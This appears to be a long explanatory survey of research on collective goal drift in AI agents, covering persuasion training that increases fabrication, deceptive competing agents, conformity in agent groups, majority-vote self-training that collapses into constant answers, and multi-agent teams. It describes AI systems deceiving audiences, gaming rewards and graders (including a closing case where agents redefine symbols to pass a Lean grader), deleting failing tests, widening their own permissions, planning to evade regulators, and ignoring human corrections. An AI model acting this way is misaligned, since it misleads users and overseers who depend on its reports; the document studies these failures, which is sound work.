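Later studies use different set-ups, so they are not direct replications, but they help separate the effect of competition from the effect of pleasing an audience. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up with no rival. A model plays the prosecutor in a historical London criminal trial and has three turns to persuade a simulated juror, using a fixed list of evidence. Its reward is the increase in the juror's belief that the accused is guilty.

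When a juror's belief started at 10%, Qwen3-8B raised it by 37 percentage points before training and 86 afterwards. The number of invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. After allowing for the strength of each case, Wei and colleagues found that misrepresentation and false information were among the tactics associated with the largest changes in belief, along with some honest tactics, such as logical argument.

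A model can learn to fabricate just because its audience can't or doesn't check. A rival adds pressure to keep up and makes the resulting scores look ordinary. In Wei and colleagues' trials, anyone would be able to see a prosecutor's score rising, but the rise would not be visible between two equally trained competitors.

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) have two agents compete for a contract. A client chooses between them based on what they say, and an auditor who knows their real abilities counts the falsehoods. After one contest, an agent reviews what happened and rewrites its own instructions. Both the win rate and the share of dishonest turns rose for all six models tested. GPT-5, for example, went from winning 6% of contracts to 48%, and its share of dishonest turns rose from 64% to 78%. The paper calls deception "evolutionarily stable", but a single revision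 is not enough to show that.

Agents told to look for honest strategies could also win, and Gemini won every contract that way. But their honesty is doubtful. The auditor found dishonesty in a smaller share of their turns but counted more than five separate false claims per session for Gemini and Kimi, compared with about 3.7 when agents revised their instructions freely.

Other results are more encouraging. The winning models in the *MemeEconomy* (2026) tournament were among those that behaved safely. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found that training a few open models to favour a company did not significantly increase how often they lied, while training them towards honesty made them lie less often. Agents can also get worse in ways other than dishonesty. In one condition of *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), agents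 drifted towards shorter and less accurate answers, although nobody had told them how the market paid or given them any feedback.

### Making conduct part of the contest

El and Zou instructed their models to be truthful but never rewarded truthfulness in training. Wei and colleagues tried several ways to strengthen the instruction. Describing the forbidden tactics in the prompt helped at first, but the effect faded with training, even though the model's reasoning still mentioned the ban. Training a model to recognise fabrications made it almost perfect at spotting them but hardly changed how many bad tactics it used.

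Changing the reward worked better. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 for each type of misconduct that a judging model found in a trial. A prosecutor who moves the juror from 10% to 96% earns 0.86, which is less than the 0.9 penalty for three types of misconduct. The penalty cut misconduct by about 55%, but the models became much less persuasive than those trained without it. Starting from honest examples written by a stronger model restored some of the lost persuasiveness. The method also needs a judge that can compare each claim with the evidence.

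An online marketplace often has no such judge. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, found that competing AI merchants invented product features at rates of 63–80% even when told to be honest. Their remedy uses customer complaints:

loss of reputation = c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ).

Here D is the share of buyers who complain, τ is the share the platform forgives, r is the seller's reputation from 0 to 1, and c and λ set the size of the penalty. In the simulation, τ was about 0.075 and λ about 3.6. An honest seller loses nothing if 5% of buyers complain by mistake. If 20% do, a seller with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much as one with none, because Yang and colleagues assume that buyers check trusted sellers less carefully. Sellers made up much less when a drop in reputation also triggered a note to reconsider their behavior.

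The complaint rate that a platform forgives can drift. A platform that doesn't know how often satisfied buyers complain by mistake can estimate it from the sellers with the fewest complaints. If nearly all sellers start inventing features, even the lowest complaint rates rise, and the platform forgives more complaints. Yang and colleagues say the estimate holds only while nearly honest sellers are the largest group. Measuring the rate once, on products with known features, would give the platform a fixed reference.

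Competition can also weaken protections against deception. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) found almost no deception under a system of reputation scores and seller warrants when sellers faced higher fees or debt. In a price war under the same system, deception was at about the level seen with reputation scores alone.

Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, ask what happens when an environment selects agents for their conduct as well as their success at a task. In their model, many copies of an agent face the same choice between completing a task and following a rule. Copies that take the rewarded action multiply, and the others disappear. Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and the rule in 20%, and each successful copy leaves two more:

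| Share of copies that choose the task | Chance that a given copy is rewarded | Long-run growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | extinct the first time the rule is rewarded |
| 95% | 77% | 5% |
| 80% | 68% | 21% |
| 50% | 50% | none |

If f is the share choosing the task, the population is multiplied by 2f in a task generation and by 2(1 − f) in a rule generation. Average growth over many generations is therefore 0.8 log(2f) + 0.2 log(2(1 − f)), which is highest at f = 0.8. The best share for each action always equals how often the environment rewards it, so if people never reward breaking a rule, the best share of copies that break it is zero.

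This differs from El and Zou's training, where a misleading pitch wasn't penalized if the audience liked it. It also differs from a contest, because a copy's reward doesn't depend on outperforming the others. This kind of selection produces whatever conduct the environment rewards. If an audience preferred the invented silicone, selection would produce agents that invent it, so Brennan and colleagues treat the environment as part of the alignment problem. Their evidence comes from a mathematical model and experiments with small neural networks, and they don't claim that deployed language models work the same way.

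Later training can also undo good conduct. Suppose an agent chooses each action in proportion to the rewards it remembers getting for it, and people have rewarded it 90 times for following a rule and 10 times for breaking it to do a task. It breaks the rule 10% of the time. After 20 rounds of training that reward only the task, it breaks the rule 25% of the time, and after 80 rounds, half the time. With ten times as much experience of people, it would take 800 rounds to reach half. But if the agent remembers only its last 100 rewards, 100 rounds of task-only training erase everything it learned from people, no matter how long they trained it.

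## Groups of language models that follow their own majority

An audience judged El and Zou's models. A group of language models without an audience or an answer key can still count how many of its members give the same answer. Agreement is often a sign that the answer is right, but it is a relative score, so a group whose members all make the same mistake scores as high as one whose members are all right.

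### A choice with no right answer

In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) asked groups of agents to choose between two meaningless options. Each agent started with a random option. At every step, the researchers picked one agent, showed it what all the others had chosen and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory of earlier steps, and nobody told them to agree or rewarded them for agreeing. *Science Advances* published the study in August 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*.

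Most of the models tended to choose what most of the others had chosen, which is called conformity. The researchers described the state of a group by its average opinion m, the number of agents choosing A minus the number choosing B, divided by the size of the group. It is 1 if everyone chooses A, 0 if the group is evenly split and −1 if everyone chooses B. For nearly all the models, the probability that an agent chose A was close to

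P = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly a model conforms. At β = 0 the agent tosses a coin. At β = 2, an agent that sees 52% of the others choosing A will choose A itself about 54% of the time, so a small majority tends to grow. Below β = 1 it tends to fade. Physicists use the same equation for the atoms in a magnet, which tend to line up with one another.

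Groups could reach unanimity only up to a certain size, which varied greatly between models:

| Model | Largest group likely to agree unanimously |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | more than 1,000, the largest size tested |

Even in a unanimous group, an agent with β = 2 picks the other option 1.8% of the time, so a group of 50 has about one dissenter and a group of 1,000 has about 18. Unanimity therefore requires a β of roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, or about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β also fell as the group grew.

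A group that exceeds these limits on unanimity can still have an overwhelming majority. By the same equation, 1,000 agents with β = 2 would hardly ever all agree, but about 98% of them would stay on one side.

This experiment could not show drift, because neither option was better than the other. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that the results show "a basic ingredient is in place", but not that agents can work together on complex tasks. The models tested are now old, and the more capable ones could generally reach agreement in larger groups.

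### When a majority overrides a preference

A second study gave the agents something to disagree with. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, used the same procedure with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, such as "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels". Models often lean towards one side of such a pair, so the equation needs another term:

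P = ½ {1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}.

Here h is the model's own bias, which is positive if the model favours the first opinion and negative if it favours the second. An agent with h = −0.2 that sees a 60–40 majority for the first opinion (m = 0.2) behaves like an unbiased agent that sees an even split.

A large group settles where the average opinion reproduces itself, at m = tanh[β(m + h)]. With β = 1.5 and h = −0.067, this becomes

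m = tanh(1.5m − 0.1).

An agent facing an evenly split group chooses the first opinion about 45% of the time, so the model slightly prefers the second. But the equation has three solutions:

| Average opinion m | Share choosing the first opinion | What happens there |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 90% | The group stays |
| 0.21 | 60% | The group moves away in one direction or the other |
| −0.89 | 5% | The group stays |

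In a group that starts evenly split, support for the first opinion drifts down to 5%. In a group that starts with 70% support, it climbs to 90% and can stay there, although every member would lean towards the second opinion if the group were evenly split. Each agent in the majority can see that nearly all the others share its view. A researcher who tested the agents one at a time would find only their mild preference for the second opinion.

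A group can get stuck like this only if β is above 1 and the bias is small enough. De Marzo and colleagues give the limit as

|h| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β).

The formula is easier to read when converted into what an agent would choose if it saw an even split:

| Majority force β | Largest bias that can leave a group stuck | How often an agent with that bias chooses its preferred opinion at an even split |
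|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.14 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 74% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 93% |

When conformity is strong, even a clear preference may not protect the group. More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell within this limit for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 60% for a Gemini 2.5 model and 30% for GPT-5 mini.

Groups of 50 Gemma agents that started evenly split always moved towards "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification". When only 30% supported self-identification at the start, some groups went one way and some the other, and when only 10% did, almost all settled on biological sex classification. On renewable energy versus fossil fuels, Gemma always returned to renewable energy. Llama 3.1 8B, which conforms less, also returned to its preferred side on the gender question.

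### Tipping a group and leaving it there

De Marzo and colleagues also added stubborn agents that never changed their opinion. In the worked example, where 50 ordinary agents have settled at 5% in favour of the first opinion, their equation predicts that seven stubborn supporters would not reverse the majority, but eight would move the group to about 90%. The group would stay there after the eight left, because the ordinary agents would by then see one another's new opinions. Only three stubborn opponents would be needed to bring it back, because the model's own bias favours the original majority.

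The observed tipping points were close to the predicted ones on average. For some pairs, stubborn agents numbering less than 10% of the group were enough to tip it. In one demonstration, 35 stubborn agents permanently changed the opinion of 50 Gemma agents on the gender question, but even 225 had no lasting effect on their opinion on energy.

Each agent responds to the list of opinions in its prompt, so an attacker might not need real agents. An invented list could have the same effect on a single model. A minority that posts more often than everyone else could also look like a majority.

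The evidence that models conform in these experiments is strong. The S-shaped curve still appeared when group size, prompt wording and the setting that controls how random a model's answers are changed. It is less clear how often agents doing real work would get stuck. The prompt contained only the others' opinions and a request to pick one, without arguments or evidence. The models that could reason before answering ran with reasoning switched off or set to a minimum. Changing the prompt's wording also moved some opinion pairs into or out of the range where groups get stuck.

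The two studies also found different effects of group size. In the study with meaningless options, the majority force usually weakened in larger groups. In the study of opinions, it stayed level or rose slightly between 20 and 500 agents, while the models' own bias tended to weaken. Large groups are therefore not necessarily safer.

De Marzo and colleagues call a group "misaligned" if it settles on the opinion it would have rejected from an even start. This is a narrower meaning than conflict with human values, since the pairs of opinions in the study include a choice between cats and dogs. The agents never rated themselves. The study fits collective goal drift only if following the majority counts as a kind of self-assessment and the opinion reached from an even start is the intended one.

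### Words that a group favours and its members do not

Agents do have an explicit score in the *naming game*. Two agents from a larger group meet, and each picks one of two words without knowing the other's choice. Both gain points if the words match and lose a smaller number if they don't. Each agent remembers only its last five meetings and never sees the whole group. In earlier experiments, groups of language models playing this game settled on a shared word without central direction. They could also favour one word even when individual agents had no preference.

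In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) examined how this depends on group size, using four models and eleven pairs of words with social meanings. Running thousands of language models at once would have cost too much, so they recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible set of memories. They then simulated agents with those probabilities and checked that the results closely matched games between real models.

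GPT-4o had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but its groups increasingly settled on "African" as they grew:

| Agents in the group | Groups that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

A group could reverse its members' preference. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Groups of different models could also settle on different words when the models had nearly the same initial preference. Given "her" and "his", groups of Qwen and Phi agents chose "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents chose "his".

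An agent's first choice shows only what it does with an empty memory. If it gives up one word more readily than the other after a failed match, that difference can outweigh its first preference over many meetings. A few lucky early matches can decide the result in a small group, but in a large group the luck averages out and the agents' shared habits determine the result. The group size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

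The agents can earn full points with either word, so their scores don't show which one the group has adopted. Whether the group's preference for one word counts as drift depends on what the designers wanted. Designers who only wanted agreement would have no complaint, but those who expected the group to be as neutral as its members might. Flint and colleagues similarly note that their "misalignment" is internal to the game and does not directly mean a conflict with human values.

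### Why majorities are often right

The standard defence of majority voting is that independent mistakes tend to cancel. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual formula. If each of N answers is independently correct with probability p, and N is odd, the majority is correct with probability

Σ (N choose k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k above N/2.

When p is more than one half, this approaches 1 as N grows. When p is less than one half, it approaches zero:

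| Chance that one answer is correct | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 85% | 98% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% | 2% |

The argument is even stronger for questions with many possible answers. If a model solves a problem only 30% of the time but scatters its mistakes over dozens of wrong answers, the correct answer will still be the most common.

Agents are not independent when they see each other's answers before giving their own, as in the conformity experiments. They also lose independence when they pass their work along a chain and take one another's agreement as evidence. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) models this second problem as the spread of false claims through a network.

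But agents that never communicate can share mistakes too. For example, a model might take a test of 100 questions and be right 90% of the time on 60 of them. On the other 40, it is right 20% of the time and otherwise gives the same wrong answer because it misunderstands the topic. The model averages 62 correct answers on its own, but a majority vote over many samples gets only 60. More samples remove the occasional slips on the first 60 questions, but they also make the vote choose the wrong answer more consistently on the other 40. If the model had a 62% chance of being right on every question, a large vote would get almost all of them right.

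Using several models should help if they misunderstand different things, but they may not differ enough. De Marzo and colleagues found that most of their nine models tended to lean the same way on the same opinion pairs, especially models from the same family. They suggest that this is due to overlapping training data and similar training goals.

### Training a model on its own vote

Developers can use a majority vote to train a model as well as to choose its answers. In *test-time reinforcement learning*, or TTRL, a model trains on the test questions without seeing the correct answers. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had the model answer each question 64 times and treated the most common answer as correct. They then trained the model on 32 of those attempts, giving each a reward of 1 if it matched that answer and 0 if it didn't.

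The group here consists of repeated attempts by one model, much as El and Zou's model competed with its own drafts. The results were often impressive. The first two tests in the table below are in mathematics, with AIME the harder one, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions:

| Model | Test | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2024 | 12.9% | 40.2% |
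| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 46.7% | 83.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPQA | 29.1% | 27.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AIME 2024 | 4.6% | 10.0% |
| Mistral-Nemo | AIME 2024 | 0.8% | 0% |

A trained model could also do better than a majority vote among the answers it gave before training. This is possible because the vote changes as the model learns, so skills gained on some questions can improve the vote on others. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved on tests it had not practised on, which suggests it had learned more than a list of answers.

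Two invented questions show how the same reward can both help and harm:

| | Correct answer | Most common wrong answer | Result if training follows the majority to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 40% of attempts | 15% of attempts | Always correct |
| Question B | 30% of attempts | 45% of attempts | Always wrong |

Training raises average accuracy from 35% to 50%, but it also raises the average reward from 0.425 to 1, and the reward is now the same for both questions. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves more generally that training on the majority reward pushes the model's most likely answer towards certainty, whether or not that answer is correct.

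The change can be quick. If each round of training doubled the odds of the majority answer to question B, which is wrong, that answer would reach 87% of attempts after three rounds, and the correct answer would fall from 30% to 7%.

Once all the attempts agree, the reward also can't correct a mistake. This kind of training usually subtracts the average reward for a question from each attempt's reward, so that the model learns from attempts that did better than the rest. In a unanimous vote, every attempt earns 1 and the average is 1, so the difference is zero and the reward doesn't change the model. A shared mistake cancels out, as a shared decline did in the repair crews' scores.

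### Full reward for answering zero

With enough training, a model can go beyond entrenching its mistakes and become less accurate. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with much the same kind of reward on 17,398 difficult mathematics problems. At first, the model improved about as fast as one trained with the correct answers. Its accuracy on separate tests roughly doubled, peaked after 400 to 600 training steps, and then collapsed.

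The reward jumped as the accuracy fell. The researchers read the model's outputs and found strings of seemingly random text that ended in the same final answer, almost regardless of the question.

A model that gives the same answer to every question always agrees with itself, so it earns full reward on every question, even new ones, and greater mathematical skill can't earn it more. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that the model takes this shortcut sooner on hard problems because agreement is easier to learn than the mathematics.

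*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from a smaller Qwen model trained on science questions. On a question about preparing a sucrose solution, the model's written reasoning reached the correct 68.4 grams. On another about the maximum speed of a wheel, its reasoning contained the correct formula. In both cases, the model gave 0 as its final answer. All its other attempts also ended in 0, and every attempt received the full reward.

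This is the closest match to collective goal drift among these cases. The models are meant to give correct answers, but they judge themselves by whether they agree, and a separate test with known answers provides the outside measure. The score also fails when the other attempts stay the same, because a correct attempt at question B earns nothing while the majority is wrong.

The final collapse would be easy to notice even without an answer key, because a chemistry question and a mechanics question don't normally have the same answer. The earlier kind of failure is harder to see, because a model that has settled on a plausible wrong answer to question B looks just like one that has learned the right answer to question A.

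Zuo and colleagues' models may have avoided the collapse because they were trained on small sets of questions. Shafayat and colleagues saw no fall in accuracy when they trained a model on the 30 questions of AIME 2024. The model soon answered nearly every question the same way each time it was asked, which left little for further training to reinforce. Shafayat and colleagues conjecture that a large supply of new questions keeps pushing a model towards giving one answer to all of them.

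### Ways to prevent the collapse

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies. The simplest was to test the model regularly on problems with known answers and stop training when its accuracy peaked. Holding back 1% of the training problems, about 170, was enough to find a good stopping point. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same time on all the tests they checked.

Another approach was to take the majority votes once, from the untrained model, and keep those answers as fixed labels. Training was much more stable, and the model did about as well. Some labels are wrong and stay wrong, but the model can no longer earn a full reward by answering 0 to everything, because few of the stored answers are 0.

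They also trained the model on only the easiest third of the problems. This greatly delayed the collapse, and accuracy came close to that of a model trained with correct answers on the whole set. It also worked to choose the problems on which the untrained model's attempts agreed most, so the method doesn't require an answer key. It does require that the untrained model is usually right when its attempts strongly agree.

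Later proposals mostly change how the votes count. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards a majority only when it meets a strict standard and uses negative labels to rule out some other answers. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the whole spread of answers instead of only the most common one. The Co-Rewarding method also looks for agreement between differently worded versions of a question. TTRL-Guard intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from the vote.

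*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), which surveys these last two methods, notes that their rewards still come from the model's own answers. The methods can reduce the influence of a weak majority, but they would treat a confident misunderstanding much as they treat knowledge. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that researchers still lack a formal account of when majority-vote labels are reliable.

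*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead checks the answers with external tools, so a popular wrong answer can lose to a less common one that passes the check. Like the output of the Python interpreter in Absolute Zero, a tool's result does not depend on how many attempts agree. This helps only with questions that a tool can check.

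## Teams of language-model agents that build on each other's output

When a job is too large for every agent to do in full, as in a majority vote, developers often divide it into parts, such as planning, collecting information, writing and reviewing, and give them to different agents. Each agent starts from another's output and usually checks its own work against that output instead of the original request. If the output has already moved away from the request, an agent can do its part correctly, pass its check and carry the error forward.

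### A report that passes every check

Suppose a city library asks a team of five agents whether its evening hours serve people who work during the day, and whether it should keep them. Only the planner reads the question itself:

| Agent | What it hands on | The check it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | "Find out how far the evening hours meet working people's needs" | The plan covers the library's question |
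| Data agent | 40 visits an hour in the evening and 65 in the daytime, "as a guide to need" | The figures match the door counters |
| Analyst | "Need is 38% lower in the evening" | The arithmetic is right |
| Writer | "Close in the evening and open longer in the daytime" | The advice follows from the analyst's finding |
| Reviewer | Approval of the report | Every figure matches the analyst's finding |

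The library also has a visitor survey, which no agent opened. In a typical evening hour, 30 of the 40 visitors have daytime jobs, compared with 5 of the 65 in a typical daytime hour. The team has recommended ending the evening hours, even though they serve six times as many working people per hour as the daytime hours do.

The visitor counts and the arithmetic are correct, but the meaning shifted, first from the needs of working people to visits, and then from visits to need in general. Each version was close enough to the previous one to be accepted.

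These checks are relative scores, because they compare one agent's output with another's. A change that all the repair crews shared cancelled out of their scores. In a chain of agents, small changes add up instead. If x₀ is the request and x₁ to x₅ are the outputs of five agents, the total departure from the request is

x₅ − x₀ = (x₁ − x₀) + (x₂ − x₁) + (x₃ − x₂) + (x₄ − x₃) + (x₅ − x₄).

Only the planner's check involves the request, so if each check allows a gap of 1, the last output can be 5 away from the request without any check failing.

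Agents can also lose requirements when they hand work to one another. If a job has ten requirements, each with an independent 95% chance of surviving any one handover, and nobody restores those that are lost, all ten survive one handover 60% of the time and five handovers only 8% of the time.

The writer's check is only as reliable as the analyst's finding. Given that finding, advice to keep the evening hours would have failed the check, even though it was the right advice. If the analyst had reported how many working people come in the evening, the check would have favoured keeping those hours.

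### Shared-understanding drift

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) name both halves of this problem in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, which they wrote at Gradient Institute, an Australian research institute, for the Australian government. A *task verification gap* exists when no agent checks the system's output against the user's overall task. The library's team had this gap because its reviewer compared the team's report only with the analyst's finding, not with the library's question.

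*Shared-understanding drift* happens when agents in a shared environment keep adapting to one another until their common vocabulary, conventions or files no longer match the facts or the task. This can happen even when each agent reasons correctly from the information it has. Reid and colleagues distinguish this drift from a cascading failure, which starts with one agent's error, and from a false consensus, in which agents that discuss or vote settle on a wrong answer, partly through conformity.

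The library's team would drift in this sense if it kept working together. The data agent might stop looking for surveys because the reviewer always accepts door counts. The planner might then write its plans in terms of visits because those plans get approved fastest. After a year, "need" could mean "visits per hour" throughout the team's notes without any agent having decided on the change, much as "punk" came to mean "child" in the translation game.

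In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and files. According to Reid and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name, and every agent that later found the file took it as proof that the list existed. The four agents searched for the list for four days, each spending more than eight hours on it. People repeatedly told them that there was no list, but they kept searching until a human stopped them.

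This case is partly a cascading failure, because it began with something one agent made up. The agents were also hardly satisfied with their results, since they were still searching. But the case does show how an agent can read another agent's mistake in a file and treat it as evidence. People were telling the agents the truth, which gave them an outside measure, but this didn't help until someone enforced it. Reid and colleagues add that current benchmarks test how easily an agent adopts a wrong answer, but not how firmly it holds on to one afterwards.

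### How often teams break down

Cemri and colleagues (2025) produced the best-known taxonomy of such failures. According to Reid and colleagues, about a third of failures in multi-agent systems came from poor coordination between agents. Some agents strayed from the task or acted against their own stated reasoning. Others withheld information that another agent needed, or guessed when they should have asked. Cemri and colleagues attribute such failures to agents not working out what information other agents have or need, or what those agents are about to do.

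The third is a share of failures, not of all tasks, and much of it is not drift. An agent that withholds a figure has made an ordinary mistake, which might show up at the next step. Wandering from the task is closest to drift, especially when the other agents adjust to the new direction.

Later agents don't reliably repair earlier mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of teams with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the agents after the planner corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them. Agents that review each other's work can also start approving it unchecked over time. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that this happened in 93.6% of runs.

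### More profitable and less ethical

A team can also lose part of its goal because no member is responsible for that part. *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic in April 2026, compared single agents with teams built from the same models on 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with an ethical one. In ten of the tasks, the agents worked in a consultancy advising a client, in situations based on enforcement actions by US federal agencies. In the other two, a project manager and several coders wrote software, such as a news recommender that should attract many views but spread little misinformation.

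On all 12 tasks, the teams scored higher on business and lower on ethics than the single agents did. The researchers put both scores on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the largest gaps came from a bank that wanted to earn more from consumer loans:

| Who advised the bank | Business score | Ethics score |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| A team of agents | 0.80 | 0.35 |

The single agent, a Claude Opus 4.1 model, recognised that the most profitable customers were the ones a predatory lender would choose. It refused to target them and proposed programmes to improve customers' finances. The team, whose agents used the same model, proposed finding customers in low-income postcodes and offering them 18-month loans that would refinance automatically. It also planned how to keep regulators from looking too closely.

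The agents in the software teams split the work into pieces and solved them separately, and none kept track of the ethical goal for the whole system. The consultancy's specialists similarly concentrated on their own jobs, such as web searches or financial projections. Some agents did raise ethical concerns by email, but others ignored them or left them out of later conversations.

Lost information does not fully explain the problem, because agents also ignored emails. A specialist that judges itself by the projections it delivers has no reason to act on a colleague's objection, and the team's business score improves when the objection disappears. Each specialist's work could seem competent when checked separately. The loss shows up in the ethics score, an outside measure that covers the whole proposal.

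The match with collective goal drift is only partial. Shen, Zhu and colleagues compared teams with single agents and did not track a team as it moved away from a goal it had once served. The client had asked for higher profits, so whether the team failed depends partly on whose goal counts, as it did with the firms whose copying made goods cheaper. The tasks also made it impossible to do fully well on both business and ethics. On some tasks, the teams' solutions scored high on ethics and moderately on business, which a real client might prefer.

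The gap depended strongly on the model. Sonnet 4 behaved much like Opus 4.1, but the ethics gap in the consultancy was much smaller with Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested specifically for safety in agent work. Models from other companies also showed a smaller gap, but they started lower on the values that Anthropic sets for Claude. A small gap can therefore mean either that a team kept its members' good conduct or that its members behaved less well to begin with. The share of agents with adversarial prompts mattered, but other changes to how the team was organised made little difference.

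### Drift in one agent, and drift that another agent inherits

An agent can lose its goal without being part of a team. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) instructed a single agent to manage a simulated investment fund, either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent read emails from unhappy stakeholders and news of rival funds doing better. These messages all favoured the opposite goal, but none contained a direct instruction to change goals.

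The researchers also ran each agent without pressure as a fixed reference. If the agent put 80% of its available budget into the right kind of stock without pressure and 60% with it, its drift score was 0.2. They tested four models and repeated each run with 20 random variations.

All four models drifted under pressure. Their average scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 with a plain instruction to maximise profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 with a plain instruction to minimise emissions. A stronger instruction, which called the goal the agent's "one and only" goal and told it to ignore the other, significantly reduced drift in every case. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

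Newer models drift much less under this pressure. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with a profit goal and found essentially no drift in any model except the older GPT-4o-mini. They then gave other models the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and had them continue it for ten more quarters.

Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had held to the goal when they started from scratch, now mostly moved further away from it. Versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini that reasoned before acting usually identified the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. In a longer test, where the agent had to pursue a temporary goal and then switch back, only GPT-5.1 always recovered within ten quarters.

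Many of the models in that longer test invested new money correctly but failed to sell the unsuitable stocks they had inherited. An agent in a team could easily make the same error, doing its own part well but leaving another agent's mistake in place. Replacing a weak agent with a better model may not be enough if the new model starts from the old agent's record.

The main test used the record of a single GPT-4o-mini run, so another record might have had a different effect. The influence of an inherited record also differed in a simulated emergency room, where agents had to decide which patients to treat first, and Menon and colleagues call it highly dependent on the setting. Both studies concern a component of team drift, the tendency to treat what has already happened as a guide to what the task is, but they do not examine agents that judge themselves against each other.

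### Rules that lose their force

Teams can lose limits as well as goals. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, use the term *constraint drift* for safety rules that stop governing what agents do as work passes between them. The rule may still stand in the original instructions and even in the final summary. Li and colleagues divide the problem into five modes, which they illustrate with agents that write code:

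| Mode | How the rule loses its force | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Memory drift | An agent forgets it or remembers it loosely | "Do not delete outside auth" (the login code) becomes "clean up irrelevant files" |
| Authority drift | Permission widens as agents delegate work | An agent with permission only to read starts editing live settings |
| Information-flow drift | Private material enters messages, memory or tools | A secret access key appears in a message between agents |
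| Accountability drift | Records no longer show why an action was allowed | An agent deletes a file, and nobody can establish whether it had permission |
| Utility-induced drift | Breaking the rule improves the task score | An agent deletes a failing test and reports success |

Li and colleagues derived the modes in this framework from the points where agents pass rules along, not from a count of failures. They say that the modes overlap and that others may exist. Their position paper also replays cases from AgentLeak, a privacy benchmark. In the replay, filtering the final answer could make a system look safe while its internal messages still exposed private information. This supports the idea that checks on the final output can miss a broken rule, but it doesn't show how common each mode is.

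Utility-induced drift most resembles collective goal drift, because the agents' success rate rises as the rule weakens. The other four kinds of drift can happen without affecting any agent's score.

### When 24 agents objected

An experiment at Google DeepMind gives some reason to doubt that agents simply go along with what other agents on their team do. The first-hand report is *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. According to tbreak, a technology news site, Davide Paglieri and five colleagues posted it on 3 September 2026. Clark (2026) quotes it at length in *Import AI 472*.

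The researchers gave 71 mathematics problems to 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. They had a message board, private messages and a shared library that stored every proof the automatic grader accepted. The researchers told them to write genuine proofs and warned that any attempt to get around the grader would earn "zero credit".

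In its first 57 minutes, the group honestly solved 37 problems. One agent then found that it could redefine the symbols in a problem to make the statement trivial. A student could similarly "prove" that 9 is prime by redefining "prime" to mean "equal to itself". The grader looked for banned words and checked that the fixed parts of the file were unchanged and that the proof ran without errors. It did not check whether the proof still established the original claim. Other agents found the trick in the library, and within 27 minutes the remaining 34 problems also counted as solved.

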